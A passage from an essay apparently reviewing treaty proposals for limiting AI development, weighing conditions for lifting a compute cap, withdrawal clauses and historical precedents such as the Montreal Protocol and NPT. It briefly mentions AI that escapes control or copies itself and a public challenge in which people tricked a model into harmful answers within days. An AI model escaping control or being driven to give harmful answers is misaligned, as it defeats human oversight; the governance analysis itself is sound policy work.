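- **Preservation of sovereignty:** governments should keep enough freedom to change course, or they may break the agreement or refuse to sign.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

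Finke ranks accuracy highest, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The order depends on how frightened the parties are. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or more, and Finke thinks such fears led governments to accept inspections they would otherwise have considered intrusive. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would be about as worried.

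His ratings of the candidates are:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No harmful AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
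| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed date is simple, but it would end the limit whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected the limit to lapse could also spend its last years preparing to race, a problem shared by the 2040 date in Plan A. If the limit instead ended after a period without incidents, someone who wanted to prolong it could cause incidents deliberately. A lack of incidents with weak models is also little evidence that stronger ones are safe. A global project would remove the race between companies, but governments might never agree to create something so powerful.

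Progress in safety is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy, but he cannot say exactly what would count as progress. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council and resent its power. The parties could instead require a technical result, such as provably safe AI, a full explanation of how a model produces its answers, or a model that nobody can trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a test in which nobody tricked a model into giving harmful answers to all ten questions in 3,000 hours of trying. When the organisers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

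### Finke's recommendation

Finke would therefore leave the choice of conditions until later. The parties would impose the limit for five years and immediately set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or end it.

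Finke's model for limiting AI is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before deciding what to restrict. Binding limits followed two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI advances much faster than ozone loss, Finke would start with the restrictions and postpone only the rules for ending them.

Any member could also leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a case where a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to act by the time the outsider was ready to train. Four months' notice is short by the standards of other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that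 Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau examined.

The notice period protects a departing member more than the remaining ones. A departing member that already had a working data centre could finish a model four to six months after the notice expired, so the others would have at most eight to ten months' warning. The draft treaty's one-year notice period would give them longer. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty did fairly well without an early exit.

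The five-year term worries me less for its length than for what happens at the end of it.

If the parties disagree, the limit lapses, so any government can end it by refusing an extension. New START ended in much this way, when Washington left an offer to extend its limits unanswered. The NPT had a safer rule. After an initial term of 25 years, a majority of members could choose only whether to extend the treaty for a fixed period or forever, and in 1995 they extended it forever. Finke does suggest letting a chosen group of members approve the next phase if unanimity looks unlikely.

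A compute cap would also weaken during those five years. If efficiency tripled each year, the effective computation it allowed would grow 243-fold, so the cap would already be much looser by the time the parties debated relaxing it. Finke thinks limits on capability, such as a ban on AI that can copy itself without help, might avoid the need for relaxation conditions, but nobody has yet defined such capabilities well enough to stop companies from evading the limits.

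### Temporary limits and permanent ones

*If Anyone Builds It* advises treating monitoring as temporary because it predicts that researchers will eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI or somebody will evade the ban. Even studying today's models to make them safer could lead to such methods, since a partial understanding might be enough to build more efficient AI long before it is enough to control it. The book also opposes a permanent limit and expresses hope that humanity's descendants will explore the stars and become whatever they wish.

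Their preferred way out is to use biotechnology to make people much more intelligent. They want researchers capable enough to expect an engineering project to finish on time only when it will. Such people might manage the step to superintelligence at the first attempt, which today's scientists probably could not, because they learn by trial and error.

This plan needs a long pause. If it depends on editing embryos, the first children would take about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers, even if the technique were ready today. No single treaty that set numerical limits lasted that long. Governments would also have to drop their restraint on inherited gene editing while keeping it on AI. Methods that worked on adults would be quicker and avoid that conflict, but nobody knows how to raise an adult's intelligence that much.

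Finke cites Aguirre for the opposite view, that humanity should never build certain kinds of AI, so an agreement needs no condition for lifting the ban. International law allows such treaties. The UN Charter, for example, has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members generally can't leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. All the parties together can still end the treaty. A single member might also try to leave by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed, for instance because an outsider was about to overtake everyone.

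Aguirre's later proposal is less absolute, since his agency could raise the caps if developers proved that their systems were safe. He therefore agrees with *If Anyone Builds It* that nobody should build a superintelligence that people can't control, but they differ over what to plan for. Aguirre can wait indefinitely for a proof of safety, because he expects Tool AI to provide many of the benefits in the meantime. *If Anyone Builds It* expects the limit to fail eventually, so it treats the years gained as wasted unless somebody uses them to prepare a way out.
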